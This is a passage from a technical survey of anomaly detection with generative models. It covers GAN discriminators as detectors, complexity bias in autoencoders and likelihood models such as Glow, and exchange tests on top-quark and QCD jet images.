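$$\frac{1 - D^*(x)}{D^*(x)} = \frac{p_g(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)} = \pi\,\frac{p_{\text{novel}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)} + (1 - \pi).$$

The right-hand side increases with $p_{\text{novel}}/p_{\text{data}}$, so the discriminator ranks inputs in the same order as the Neyman–Pearson test and is an optimal detector for these anomalies. This holds for any $\pi$ above zero, even if the generator produces mostly normal data.

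For example, let the normal data follow $N(0,1)$ and the anomalies $N(4,1)$, and let anomalies make up 10% of the generator's output. The optimal score is 0.526 at 0 and 0.003 at 4, so the two are easy to tell apart. At −4, however, the score is again 0.526, so the discriminator accepts that point too. The proposition guarantees good performance only on anomalies distributed like those the discriminator trained on.

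The share $\pi$ does matter for a trained network, which only approximates $D^*$. The optimal score cannot exceed $1/(2-\pi)$, which is 0.526 when $\pi$ is 10% and 0.5003 when it is 0.1%. When $\pi$ is small, normal inputs and mild anomalies get nearly the same score, and small errors in the network can put them in the wrong order. At $\pi = 0$, the generator is perfect and every score on the normal data is ½.

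$p_{\text{novel}}$ is unknown, and Kliger and Fleishman acknowledge that nobody can design a generator to sample from it without either labelled anomalies or an unlabelled collection that contains some. A hospital with a large archive of unsorted scans has such a collection and could use it as negatives in place of a generator. A user with only normal data has neither. Ordinary GAN training adds to the problem because it pushes the generator towards $\pi = 0$.

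Kliger and Fleishman therefore settle for a generator that produces a mixture of normal data and other data, some of which falls where normal data are rare. This requirement rules out a generator that produces only a few typical examples. To get this mixture, they train the generator with feature matching, which compares real and generated data only by the average values of the discriminator's internal features. Two different distributions can have the same averages, so the generator may also produce samples around the normal data.

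They supported this with earlier experiments on two synthetic datasets, where feature matching produced points both on and around the data. They then tested the method on images, using a discriminator also trained on class labels. The proposition does not apply to these detectors unless the extra samples happen to be distributed like the real anomalies.

### Choosing negatives without knowing the anomalies

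A uniform generator is the simplest choice for someone who knows nothing about the anomalies. If $p_g$ is a constant $c$ over all allowed inputs, then

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + c},$$

which rises with the density of the normal data. A threshold on the score then accepts every input whose density is above some level, and Kliger and Fleishman call this a level-set detector. It has no blind side, as the table shows, and by the Neyman–Pearson lemma it is optimal if the anomalies really are spread uniformly.

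Kliger and Fleishman point out that uniform sampling is inefficient in high dimensions. Even if normal MNIST images could use 90% of each pixel's range, a uniformly random image would fall within all 784 ranges with probability about $10^{-36}$. In practice, every negative example would look like static. A discriminator can separate static from digits without learning anything about the boundary of the normal data, so it would learn very little about letters or malformed digits.

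Several groups therefore place the negatives close to the normal data. Wang and colleagues add a term to the generator's loss that lowers the probability it assigns to normal data, and use feature matching to keep the generator's outputs near that data. On two synthetic datasets, shaped like circles and moons, a generator trained without the term reproduced the shapes almost exactly, while one trained with it placed many points just outside them. The term's weight is a compromise, because too large a weight disrupts training.

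*ALGAN* (Murase and Fukumizu, 2022) trains the generator only on noise from a standard Gaussian. It also trains the discriminator to reject the generator's outputs for noise with a larger standard deviation, for example four times as large. In the paper's two-dimensional example, the normal data followed a Gaussian and these additional outputs surrounded it, much like those of the wide generator in the table. The discriminator could therefore still reject points outside the normal data after the ordinary fakes had become indistinguishable from it.

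*Regularized Cycle Consistent Generative Adversarial Network for Anomaly Detection* (2020) adds negatives from a distribution that the user chooses, called a penalty distribution. The effect is easy to calculate for an ordinary discriminator. If half the negatives come from a chosen density $t$ and the other half from a perfect generator, then

$$D^*(x) = \frac{1}{1.5 + 0.5\,t(x)/p_{\text{data}}(x)}.$$

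This is Kliger and Fleishman's mixture with $\pi = ½$ and $t$ in place of $p_{\text{novel}}$. The score no longer flattens out when the generator becomes perfect, but it now depends on $t$, which stands in for the unknown anomalies. In the paper's experiments, the choice of $t$ had relatively little effect on detection.

Surrounding the data is also much easier in two dimensions than in the space of images with hundreds of pixels. The images Murase and Fukumizu generated were slightly degraded versions of normal ones, so they could plausibly stand in for a scratched surface but not for an unrelated object.

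### The argument from finite training sets

Han, Chen and Liu (2020), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, object that the equilibrium argument does not describe discriminators trained in practice. The argument is about two continuous distributions, but a real training set is a finite list of examples. A generator with a continuous output distribution also produces inputs between and around those examples, so its distribution can never exactly match the training set. Han and colleagues argue that a trained discriminator gives high scores to the training examples and low scores to inputs far from them.

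They prove a version of this for the Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator is called a critic and outputs any real number instead of a probability. The critic maximises its average score on the training examples minus its average score on generated data. It must also be 1-Lipschitz, which means that the scores of two inputs may differ by no more than the distance between them. Let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the training examples. By their theorem, the optimal critic satisfies

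$$D^*(x) = \max_i \big[\,D^*(x_i) - \|x - x_i\|\,\big]$$

at every $x$ that the generator can produce.

The formula holds because lowering the score of a generated input improves the objective, but the Lipschitz condition stops the score from dropping more than $\|x - x_i\|$ below that of any training example $x_i$. The formula gives the lowest value that satisfies all these limits, and the resulting function is 1-Lipschitz by the triangle inequality. If all training examples have the same score, the critic ranks inputs by their distance to the nearest one. This score falls in every direction away from the training data, so it would not have the blind side of the Gaussian example.

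### How far this rescues the score

The theorem covers only inputs that the generator can produce. Han and colleagues state that the critic's value at any other input, apart from the training examples, does not affect the objective. The Lipschitz condition limits these values only loosely. Suppose the only training example is 0, with a score of 0, and the generator produces numbers between 0 and 1. The critic may give −10 any score from −10 to 10, so it could score this anomaly well above the training example.

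Even where the theorem applies, training may barely enforce it. The shifted generator, for example, can in principle produce any number. Suppose the leftmost training example is −3 and has a score of 3. By the theorem, −10 should then have a score of −4. A critic whose score kept rising to the left would give −10 a score of 10 instead, but its objective would be only about 0.00001 worse, because 3 in 100,000 generated samples fall to the left of −3. A network trained on batches of a few hundred samples would rarely receive any signal to correct this.

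The proof also relies on the Lipschitz condition. An ordinary discriminator has no such limit, and its optimum on a finite training set is 1 at each training example and 0 at everything else the generator can produce. A new normal image that the generator could produce would then get the same score as an anomaly. Goodfellow and colleagues warned that a discriminator trained to its optimum on finite data would overfit, which was one reason they alternated short updates of the two networks. They also noted that their proofs do not strictly apply to real networks, which can represent only some distributions. Han and colleagues expect a principle similar to their theorem to hold for other types of GAN but do not prove it.

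Overfitting also affects the Wasserstein critic, which gives a new normal input a lower score because it lies at some distance from every training example. Han and colleagues saw signs of overfitting when they plotted the internal features of a single discriminator. Normal test inputs were separate from the training examples but mixed with the anomalies. When they trained three generators and three discriminators together, the normal test inputs overlapped with the training examples and the anomalies moved away. They attribute this to the generators together covering more of the input space, which gives the discriminators more varied negatives. An imperfect generator also helps by adding variety to the negatives, such as shirts with uneven sleeves.

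These plots do not directly support using $D(x)$ as a score, because the score that Han and colleagues usually use does not include the discriminator's final output. Like AnoGAN's score, it combines reconstruction error with a difference in discriminator features. Detection improved as they gave the feature term more weight, so the discriminator had learned something useful.

Haloui and colleagues tested a critic's output on its own. They accepted any input whose score lay within the range of scores on the training data. This rule also rejects inputs that score too high, such as the input −10 in the Gaussian example. It looked promising on the seven clusters in the plane, where some of the generator's points still fell outside the clusters. But when they trained on the digits 1 to 9, the critic could not separate the zeros from the other digits. They suspected that the jump from 2 dimensions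 to 784 was the cause, and they thought the theoretical case for using the critic alone was unclear.

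## Why simple inputs can look normal

An autoencoder may reconstruct a particular anomaly well because of its random initial weights or the shape of its training data, but it reconstructs simple inputs well more consistently. A blank or very smooth image often gets a lower reconstruction error than the detailed images in the training data, and a GAN's discriminator can also classify a blank image as real. The tendency to rate simple inputs as normal and complex ones as anomalous, whatever the training data, is called complexity bias.

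### Two parts of an error

Some inputs are hard for any network to squeeze through a short code. A photograph of gravel contains thousands of details that don't follow from one another, while a photograph of a clear sky contains almost none. One can therefore write an input's reconstruction error as a sum:

$$\text{error}(x) = \text{difficulty}(x) + \text{misfit}(x).$$

Difficulty is the reconstruction error that a general-purpose autoencoder would have on the input if it had the same code size but was trained on images of every kind. Misfit is the detector's reconstruction error minus the difficulty, and it depends on what the detector learned from its training data. Misfit is usually negative for normal inputs, because a specialised network should reconstruct images like its training data more accurately than a general one.

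The detector applies its threshold to the sum of difficulty and misfit, although only the misfit indicates whether the input comes from the training source. Suppose a normal photograph has a difficulty of 12 and a misfit of −2, for an error of 10, and a blank image has a difficulty of 0 and a misfit of 3, for an error of 3. The blank image fits the training data worse by 5, but it is easier by 12, so it looks more normal. With a complex anomaly, difficulty and misfit both raise the error, which makes the detector seem better than it is.

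For autoencoders this split is only bookkeeping. Each choice of general-purpose network gives a different difficulty, and the misfit is whatever is left over.

### A four-pixel example

Take greyscale images of four pixels in a row, with values from 0 to 10. Any such image can be written as

$$(m + c + s,\;\; m + c - s,\;\; m - c + t,\;\; m - c - t),$$

where $m$ is the overall brightness, $c$ is the contrast between the left and right halves, and $s$ and $t$ are the texture within each half. Let brightness and left-right contrast be the two directions in which the training images vary most. Every training image also has some texture, with $s$ and $t$ between 2 and 4 in size and random in sign.

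A linear autoencoder with a two-number code keeps the two directions of greatest variation. It stores $m$ and $c$, drops $s$ and $t$, and so replaces the two pixels in each half with their average. The mean squared error is $(s^2 + t^2)/2$.

| Input | In the training data? | Copy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 1, 8, 2) | Yes | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 12.5 |
| (8, 4, 3, 7) | Yes | (6, 6, 5, 5) | 4 |
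| (5, 5, 5, 5) | No, flat grey | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 0 |
| (9, 9, 2, 2) | No, two flat halves | (9, 9, 2, 2) | 0 |
| (10, 0, 0, 10) | No, stronger texture | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 25 |

Normal images have errors between 4 and 16. The detector flags the image with the stronger texture, but it ranks every flat image as more normal than every training image, so its AUROC on flat images is 0.

A general-purpose method would also average neighbouring pixels to halve the size of a picture. The error therefore reflects only how difficult an image is to compress, and the network has learned nothing specific to its training data. If flat images are instead the normal data, with the same variation in brightness and contrast, and textured images are the anomalies, training produces the same network and the same errors, but the AUROC is now 1. Physicists have seen a similar reversal in autoencoders trained on particle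 jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce.

A small change to the example adds some misfit. If all training images have an overall brightness of 5 and the network stores only $c$, it returns the flat image (7, 7, 7, 7) as (5, 5, 5, 5). The error is 4, all of it misfit, which is still well below the first normal image's error of 12.5. A flat image would need a brightness above 8.5 to exceed that.

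### Why complex normal data hurt detection

Complex normal data have larger errors, so a simple anomaly can have a larger error and still fall below them. The errors are also more spread out. If $s$ and $t$ in the example followed a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean and standard deviation of the error would both be $\sigma^2$, so doubling $\sigma$, the strength of the texture, would quadruple both.

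Spread does damage even when anomalies have the larger errors on average. If normal and anomalous errors both follow Gaussians, with means that differ by $\Delta$ and standard deviations $\sigma_n$ and $\sigma_a$, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_n^2 + \sigma_a^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Here is the effect of the spread when the gap between the means stays at 2:

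| Standard deviation of both groups | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.64 |

A scratch that adds 2 to the error is obvious on smooth tiles and easy to miss on a carpet.

Complex, varied normal data also need a more flexible model with a larger code. This brings back the capacity dilemma, because a larger code can also reconstruct abnormal inputs better. Storing $s$ as a third number would cut the error of (9, 1, 8, 2) from 12.5 to 4.5, but the network would then copy any texture in the left half, including textures far stronger than those in training. With a fourth number, it would copy every image perfectly.

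The third problem is that squared error counts all pixels equally, though the features that define a class may fill only a few of them. Suppose a network trained on cats reconstructs a dog's ears and muzzle badly, with a squared error of 0.04 at each of 50 pixels. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 1,024 pixels, this adds about 0.002 to the mean squared error. If differences in background and fur give the mean squared errors of both cats and dogs a standard deviation of 0.01, the AUROC is only 0.56. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that distances between images in pixel space reflect colour, brightness and texture rather than subject.

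All three problems remain when anomalies are as complex as the normal data, as in most one-class tests. Complexity bias is an additional problem when the anomalies are simpler.

### The same reversal in likelihood models

The best-known evidence for complexity bias comes from models that output a probability density $p(x)$. A normalizing flow, one such model, is an invertible network that turns an image into an equally long list of numbers following a standard Gaussian, which makes the image's density computable. Researchers usually report $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, in bits per dimension. This is roughly how many bits per pixel value a compression scheme built from the model would need to store the image. A low value means a high likelihood, so it should indicate a normal input.

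In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow called Glow on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 test images scored 3.46 bits per dimension, SVHN's house numbers 2.39, and images of a single colour 0.59, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST likewise gave MNIST digits a higher likelihood than clothes. However, a Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than SVHN images.

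They also found that SVHN had the higher likelihood in VAEs and in PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it. SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five networks did not help either.

For likelihoods, the two-part split is an exact result about averages. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, write the average cost of inputs from a source $Q$ under a model $P_\theta$ as

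$$-\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = H(Q) + D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta).$$

The entropy $H(Q)$ is the average negative log-likelihood of samples from $Q$ under a perfect model of $Q$. The divergence is the increase in that average from using a model of a different distribution. If the normal data have much higher entropy than the anomalies, the anomalies can have a higher average log-likelihood than the normal data, even under a perfect model of the normal data.

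The figures that Nalisnick and colleagues report are enough to estimate both parts. They also trained Glow on SVHN and on MNIST, and a network's cost on its own dataset is an estimate of that dataset's difficulty. (It is somewhat too high, since no network fits its data perfectly.)

| Network trained on | Test images | Difficulty | Misfit | Total bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 0 | 3.46 |
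| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.06 | 0.33 | 2.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 | 0 | 2.96 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.26 | 0.57 | 1.83 |

House numbers save 1.41 bits on difficulty and lose only 0.33 on misfit.

Nalisnick and colleagues gave a narrower explanation. SVHN's pixels have about the same average values as CIFAR-10's but smaller variances, so its images lie closer to the centre of the data, where the density is high. When they moved pixel values towards mid-grey, the likelihood of both datasets rose. Their derivation is approximate and covers only flows that stretch space equally everywhere, but it adds a useful distinction between two ways an image can be simple, low contrast and lack of detail.

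The reversal also depends on the model. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) tested a newer flow, ResFlow, on dataset pairs in both directions. If a score did not depend on the training data at all, swapping the two datasets would turn an AUROC of $A$ into $1 - A$, and the two results would add up to 1. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN they were 0.026 and 0.997, which add up to 1.02, so the ranking hardly depended on which dataset the network had trained on. For Fashion-MNIST and MNIST they were 0.880 and 0.979, so ResFlow did not reverse this pair as Glow had, although Kim and Yoon also prepared the images differently.

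*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports the same effect outside images, in recordings of brain activity. The more a distortion smoothed the signals, the higher their likelihood, and recordings with completely flat channels also scored high.

### Measuring complexity and subtracting it

In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) measured the complexity of each image by compressing it with a lossless format such as PNG and dividing the compressed size in bits by the number of pixel values. The resulting input complexity, $L(x)$, is in bits per dimension, the same unit as the model's negative log-likelihood.

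They then scored 12 image collections with models trained on CIFAR-10. Constant colours had the highest likelihood, followed by handwritten characters, digits and clothes, while random noise had the lowest. The correlation between $L(x)$ and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96 for these models, and between −0.75 and −0.78 for models trained on Fashion-MNIST. Constant colours and noise are at opposite extremes of both measures, which probably strengthens these correlations.

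Compressed size, which requires no trained model, had an AUROC of 0.077 for telling SVHN from CIFAR-10, close to the 0.083 for Glow's likelihood. On traffic signs, compressed size had an AUROC of 0.356 and Glow's likelihood had 0.609, so the trained model did add something there.

In a more controlled experiment, Serrà and colleagues took images of random noise, averaged the pixels in square blocks, and enlarged the results back to full size. Blocks of 2 by 2 pixels give slightly simpler images, and a block of 32 by 32 gives a single colour. The likelihood under the CIFAR-10 model rose as the blocks grew, although none of the images resembled those in CIFAR-10. Serrà and colleagues attribute the rise to the images' decreasing complexity. But averaging noise also pulls pixels towards mid-grey, so lower contrast may explain part of the rise.

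Their corrected score subtracts the complexity from the model's cost:

$$S(x) = -\tfrac{1}{n}\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

A high $S$ indicates an anomaly. The compressor acts as a general model of all images, and $S$ compares it with the model trained on normal data, so it is an estimate of the misfit. These are the results for Glow with FLIF, a modern compression format:

| Anomalies | AUROC of likelihood | AUROC of $S$ |
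|---|---|---|
| Constant colours | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.564 | 0.618 |

In the last row, unseen CIFAR-10 images have an AUROC of 0.618 against the CIFAR-10 training images that Serrà and colleagues used as normal data. The 0.736 for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, is therefore less impressive than it looks. With PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 was 0.535. The correction removes the bias towards simple images, but it does little to separate photographs of similar complexity.

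It also depends on the compressor. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST and MNIST as the anomalies, the AUROC of $S$ was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's analysis suggests why. On average the entropy cancels, which leaves

$$D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P_\theta) - D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, R),$$

where $R$ is the model implied by the compressor. If the compressor handles the anomalies badly, the second term is large and $S$ comes out too low.

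Correcting for complexity can make a working detector fail. In Kim and Yoon's tests, a complexity-based score raised the AUROC from 0.026 to 0.794 when CIFAR-10 was normal and SVHN anomalous, but lowered it from 0.979 to 0.341 when MNIST was normal and Fashion-MNIST anomalous. Images of clothes are more complex than images of digits, so the raw likelihood's bias toward simple images had made the anomalies easier to detect. Other researchers have since tried subtracting complexity from reconstruction error.

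### What carries over to autoencoders

The results for likelihoods apply fairly directly to variational autoencoders. A VAE's full loss is an upper bound on $-\log p(x)$:

$$-\log p(x) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[-\log p(x|z)] + D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

If the decoder treats each pixel as its prediction plus Gaussian noise of fixed variance, the first term on the right is the squared reconstruction error, rescaled and shifted by a constant. A VAE that uses its full loss as a score is therefore using an approximate likelihood, which depends partly on how difficult the input is. Detectors that drop the penalty on the code, as Škvára and colleagues do, match the likelihood less closely, because reconstruction error alone is not a bound on it. The VAE that Nalisnick and colleagues tested also predicted each pixel value as one of a set of categories, so its loss did not use squared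 error.

The likelihood argument applies to plain autoencoders only by analogy, because their reconstruction error is not a likelihood. A dataset's average negative log-likelihood can never fall below its entropy, but reconstruction error has no such lower bound, since a wide enough autoencoder copies gravel and sky equally well. With a narrow bottleneck, simple images are easy to copy for much the same reason that they compress into small files. This makes it plausible that simple out-of-distribution images get lower errors than in-distribution ones, but whether that happens in a given autoencoder has to be tested.

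### Typical sets

Several other explanations compete with complexity. One relies on the fact that a distribution's point of highest density can be very unlike its typical samples. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, has its highest density at the origin, yet nearly all samples lie about 55 units away. The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. On this view, SVHN images lie in a high-density region that CIFAR-10 images practically never occupy, so a detector should flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones.

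Such a two-sided test helps with simple anomalies. When Serrà and colleagues tried one with Glow, its AUROC was 0.963 for constant colours and 0.845 for SVHN. For the faces in CelebA it fell to 0.458, below both the raw likelihood's AUROC and chance. This result fits a general objection from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem that anomalies may differ from normal data in both difficulty and misfit yet have a similar total.

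Both the benefit and the objection also apply to reconstruction error. In the four-pixel example, a rule that also flags errors below 4 catches every flat image when the code has two numbers. A similar rule would have caught Bouman and Heskes's decoded digit-like images, whose errors were far below those of any real digit. But when the network stores only the contrast, a flat image with a brightness of 8 has an error of 9, in the middle of the normal range, so no pair of thresholds can flag it without also flagging normal images.

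Newer evidence weakens the premise that normal images have nearly equal likelihoods. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) estimated the density of 50,000 greyscale photographs from ImageNet, a varied collection. The most and least likely photographs differed in density by a factor of about $10^{14{,}000}$. Small objects on blank backgrounds had high likelihoods, and dense textures had low ones. With a range this wide, a high likelihood is not unusual enough to identify an image as an anomaly. The result also shows that difficulty can vary widely within a single dataset.

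### High density in a small volume

A geometric explanation also distinguishes density from probability but doesn't need a typical set. The probability of a region is its average density times its volume. If a region is 0.01 units thick in ten directions and 1 unit wide in the rest, its volume is $10^{-20}$. A model that assigns this region a probability of one in a million gives it an average density of $10^{14}$, but will hardly ever generate a sample from it. Simple images could lie in such thin regions, because there are few ways to vary a blank image without making it more complex.

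If this is right, simple anomalies should have both a high likelihood and a low local dimension, meaning that the density around them extends in only a few directions. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, describe a detector by Kamkari and colleagues (2024) that checks for this combination, using a separate threshold for each.

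Guth and colleagues found the expected trade-off in their ImageNet model. More likely photographs had lower-dimensional surroundings, and the total probability around likely and unlikely photographs was of the same order of magnitude. However, some unlikely photographs had surroundings of nearly full dimension, which does not fit the common view that images lie on a single low-dimensional surface. The geometric explanation is also compatible with complexity bias, since simple images have few directions of variation.

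### Imperfect models

The networks may simply be poor models of their training data, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede part of this. If CIFAR-10's source could never produce a house number, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero and therefore an infinite misfit. Real networks give them a finite and rather small misfit, so in that case the networks must be wrong. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's argument that a perfect model can fail assumes that both sources can produce the same images. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a source of animal and vehicle pictures has any chance, however small, of producing a close-up of a house number.

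Better models still show the reversal. Ding and colleagues trained a diffusion model, a newer type of generative model that learns to remove noise, on CIFAR-10, and it still gave SVHN images higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 photographs and got nearly the same likelihoods from both, so chance differences between training sets can't explain why blank images get such high likelihoods. Guth and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks could still share an error because they have the same architecture.

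### Shared low-level features

A more specific version of this explanation is that a model can gain most of its likelihood by learning regularities such as the tendency of neighbouring pixels to have similar values. These regularities hold in all natural images, whether of house numbers or cats, and they hold best in smooth ones. If so, the reversal should weaken when the model works on features other than raw pixels, or on data without strong local correlations.

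Both predictions have some support. When Ding and colleagues gave their diffusion model the internal features of a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, it ranked CIFAR-10 above SVHN. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) used the same approach with CIFAR-100 as the anomalies and reached an AUROC of 0.869, where Serrà and colleagues' likelihoods had been close to chance. Both classifiers had learned from class labels, which aren't available to a detector trained only on unlabelled normal data.

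The choice of features strongly affects detection. Ding and colleagues also used ImageNet as normal data and iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, as anomalies. With features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, the AUROC was 0.993. With features from MAE, which learns by filling in missing parts of images, it was 0.414, below the chance level of 0.5, so anomalies tended to be ranked as more normal than the ImageNet images.

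Järve and colleagues explain that a ranking by density always depends on the coordinates used to represent the inputs, and pixels are only one choice. Stretching one part of a scale lowers the density there, so a change of coordinates can reverse which of two inputs has the higher density. In one dimension, replacing each value with its percentile even makes the density the same everywhere.

To test data without local correlations, Kim and colleagues ran a normalizing flow on 47 tabular datasets. It had the highest average AUROC of the 14 methods they compared, 0.858, and the reversal was rare. They attribute this to weaker correlations between columns and far fewer dimensions, usually under 100 compared with 3,072 for CIFAR-10. However, they count a reversal only if most other detectors do clearly better on the same data. The flow's AUROC was below 0.5 on the yeast dataset, but they did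 not count this as a reversal because most of the other detectors were below 0.5 too.

Kim and Yoon ran the most direct test of complexity by adding random noise to SVHN images without changing the CIFAR-10 model. The AUROC rose steadily and was close to 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, which is roughly 1% of the pixel range if pixels run from 0 to 1. The pictures still showed house numbers, so their subject can't have caused the change. But noise both adds entropy and destroys the similarity between neighbouring pixels, so this experiment can't separate the effect of entropy from that of low-level features.

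## Experiments that exchange normal and anomalous data

An exchange test checks a detector for complexity bias. Researchers train one network on dataset A and test it with B as the anomalies, then train a second network with the same settings on B and test it with A as the anomalies. A detector that has learned what its training data look like should detect the anomalies in both cases, while one with complexity bias should detect them only when they are more complex than the training data.

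### Why one direction is not enough

Suppose A is the more complex dataset, with a difficulty of 10 against 4 for B. Suppose also that each network has a misfit of 0 on the kind of data it trained on and 3 on the other kind. The average errors are then:

| | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on A | 10 | 7 |
| Network trained on B | 13 | 4 |

Training has worked here, since each dataset has a lower error under the network trained on it than under the other network. But a detector uses a single network to compare different inputs, so only the comparison within a row matters. The network trained on B gives A's inputs an error 9 higher than that of normal data, so it detects them easily. The network trained on A gives B's inputs an error 3 lower than that of normal data, so it ranks them as more normal than the normal data. The two gaps, 9 and −3, add up to the sum of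 the two misfits, 6. Difficulty cancels out of this sum because it widens one gap by exactly as much as it narrows the other.

*EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers networks that remove noise from images. It shows that the ideal denoiser for normal data has at least as large an average error on anomalies as the ideal denoiser for those anomalies. This compares two networks on the same inputs, like the entries within a column of the table. The paper concludes that anomalies will have larger errors than normal data, but that compares one network on different inputs, and it does not follow if the anomalies are easier to denoise. The paper's score, based on the denoiser's uncertainty, did rank SVHN as more anomalous than CIFAR-10 after training on CIFAR-10, but a proof of the general claim would have to rule out simple anomalies.

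AUROCs behave roughly like the gaps. If a score ignores its training data, the AUROCs before and after the exchange sum to 1. Any excess over 1 therefore indicates how much the training data contributed, and the difference between the two AUROCs indicates the bias. Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021) proposed both measures in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics* and applied them to particle jets.

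### Top-quark jets and QCD jets

Finke and colleagues used simulated jets from proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Jets that start from a light quark or a gluon are called QCD jets, after quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that shapes them. Most have a single bright core. Jets from fast top quarks are more complex because a top quark decays into three parts, each producing a smaller spray.

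Finke and colleagues represented each jet as an image of 40 by 40 pixels, where a pixel's brightness is the momentum perpendicular to the beam of the particles that land in it. They centred, rotated and mirrored every jet into a standard position, then scaled its pixel values to sum to 1. They trained a convolutional autoencoder with a 32-number bottleneck on 100,000 jets of one type and tested it on 40,000 jets of each type.

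The network was good at finding top jets after training on QCD jets (AUROC 0.912), but worse than chance at finding QCD jets after training on top jets (AUROC 0.365). Finke and colleagues list these AUROCs in their appendix and summarise them with two figures. The first is the difference between the AUROCs, 0.55. The second is the area between the two ROC curves when drawn on the same axes, 0.28, which equals the sum of the AUROCs minus 1.

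These AUROCs are averages over four networks with different initial weights. When QCD jets were the anomalies, the four values lay between 0.345 and 0.389, so unlucky initial weights cannot explain the failure. At a threshold that flags 10% of normal jets, the detector caught 68% of the top jets when they were the anomalies, but only 7% of the QCD jets when they were, which is less than the 10% that random flagging would have caught.

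### What the network learned

Finke and colleagues tracked how the network's reconstruction of one top jet changed during training. After the first pass through the data, the network returned something like the average top jet. After 10 passes it produced a blurred version of the brightest pixels, and after about 100 it reproduced the four brightest pixels very well but still left out most of the dim ones. Further training changed little. Reconstructions of the other test jets of both types showed much the same pattern.

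The network prioritizes bright pixels because a mistake on one adds far more to the squared error than a missing dim pixel does. Once the bright pixels are right, the remaining error comes mostly from the dim pixels that the network ignores, and a jet with more non-zero pixels usually has more of those. The error did rise with the number of non-zero pixels, steeply for the network trained on QCD jets and less so for the one trained on top jets. Top jets have more non-zero pixels on average, which tends to raise their error whichever jets the network was trained on.

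The pixel count only partly explains the difference in reconstruction error, because even the network trained on top jets reconstructed QCD jets better than top jets with the same number of non-zero pixels. Finke and colleagues attribute this to the three-part structure of top jets, which is harder to encode than the single core of a QCD jet.

Training had the same effects as in the table of gaps above. The network trained on top jets reconstructed top jets better and QCD jets worse than the network trained on QCD jets did, but the change was too small to outweigh the difference in difficulty between the two kinds of jet. An AUROC of 0.912 for top jets is therefore weak evidence that the autoencoder would find some other unfamiliar particle. Finke and colleagues add that the bias can help someone looking only for jets more complex than the background.

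### Brightening the dim pixels

Finke and colleagues changed the brightness scale before training so that more of each jet would influence the network. Taking the fourth root of every pixel, for example, turns a pixel 10,000 times dimmer than its neighbour into one 10 times dimmer. They then rescaled each image so that its total brightness was again 1. The most extreme version gave all non-zero pixels the same brightness.

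| Brightness scale | AUROC, top jets as anomalies | AUROC, QCD jets as anomalies | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.912 | 0.365 | 0.28 |
| Square root | 0.919 | 0.566 | 0.48 |
| Logarithmic | 0.840 | 0.662 | 0.50 |
| Fourth root | 0.744 | 0.686 | 0.43 |
| All non-zero pixels equal | 0.404 | 0.704 | 0.11 |

With the fourth root, the results in both directions are near 0.7, but the network is much worse at detecting top jets. Setting all non-zero pixels equal reverses the bias, and the network fails to detect top jets.

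The fourth root also reversed the link between error and pixel count, so that jets with fewer non-zero pixels had larger errors. Finke and colleagues explain that brightening the dim pixels makes the simplest jets more complex, and that a network trained on top jets has seen few jets with so few pixels. The rescaling probably also contributes. If $N$ equally bright pixels sum to 1, their squares sum to $N \times 1/N^2 = 1/N$, so a network that returned a blank image would have a total squared error of 0.05 on a jet with 20 such pixels and 0.02 on one with 50.

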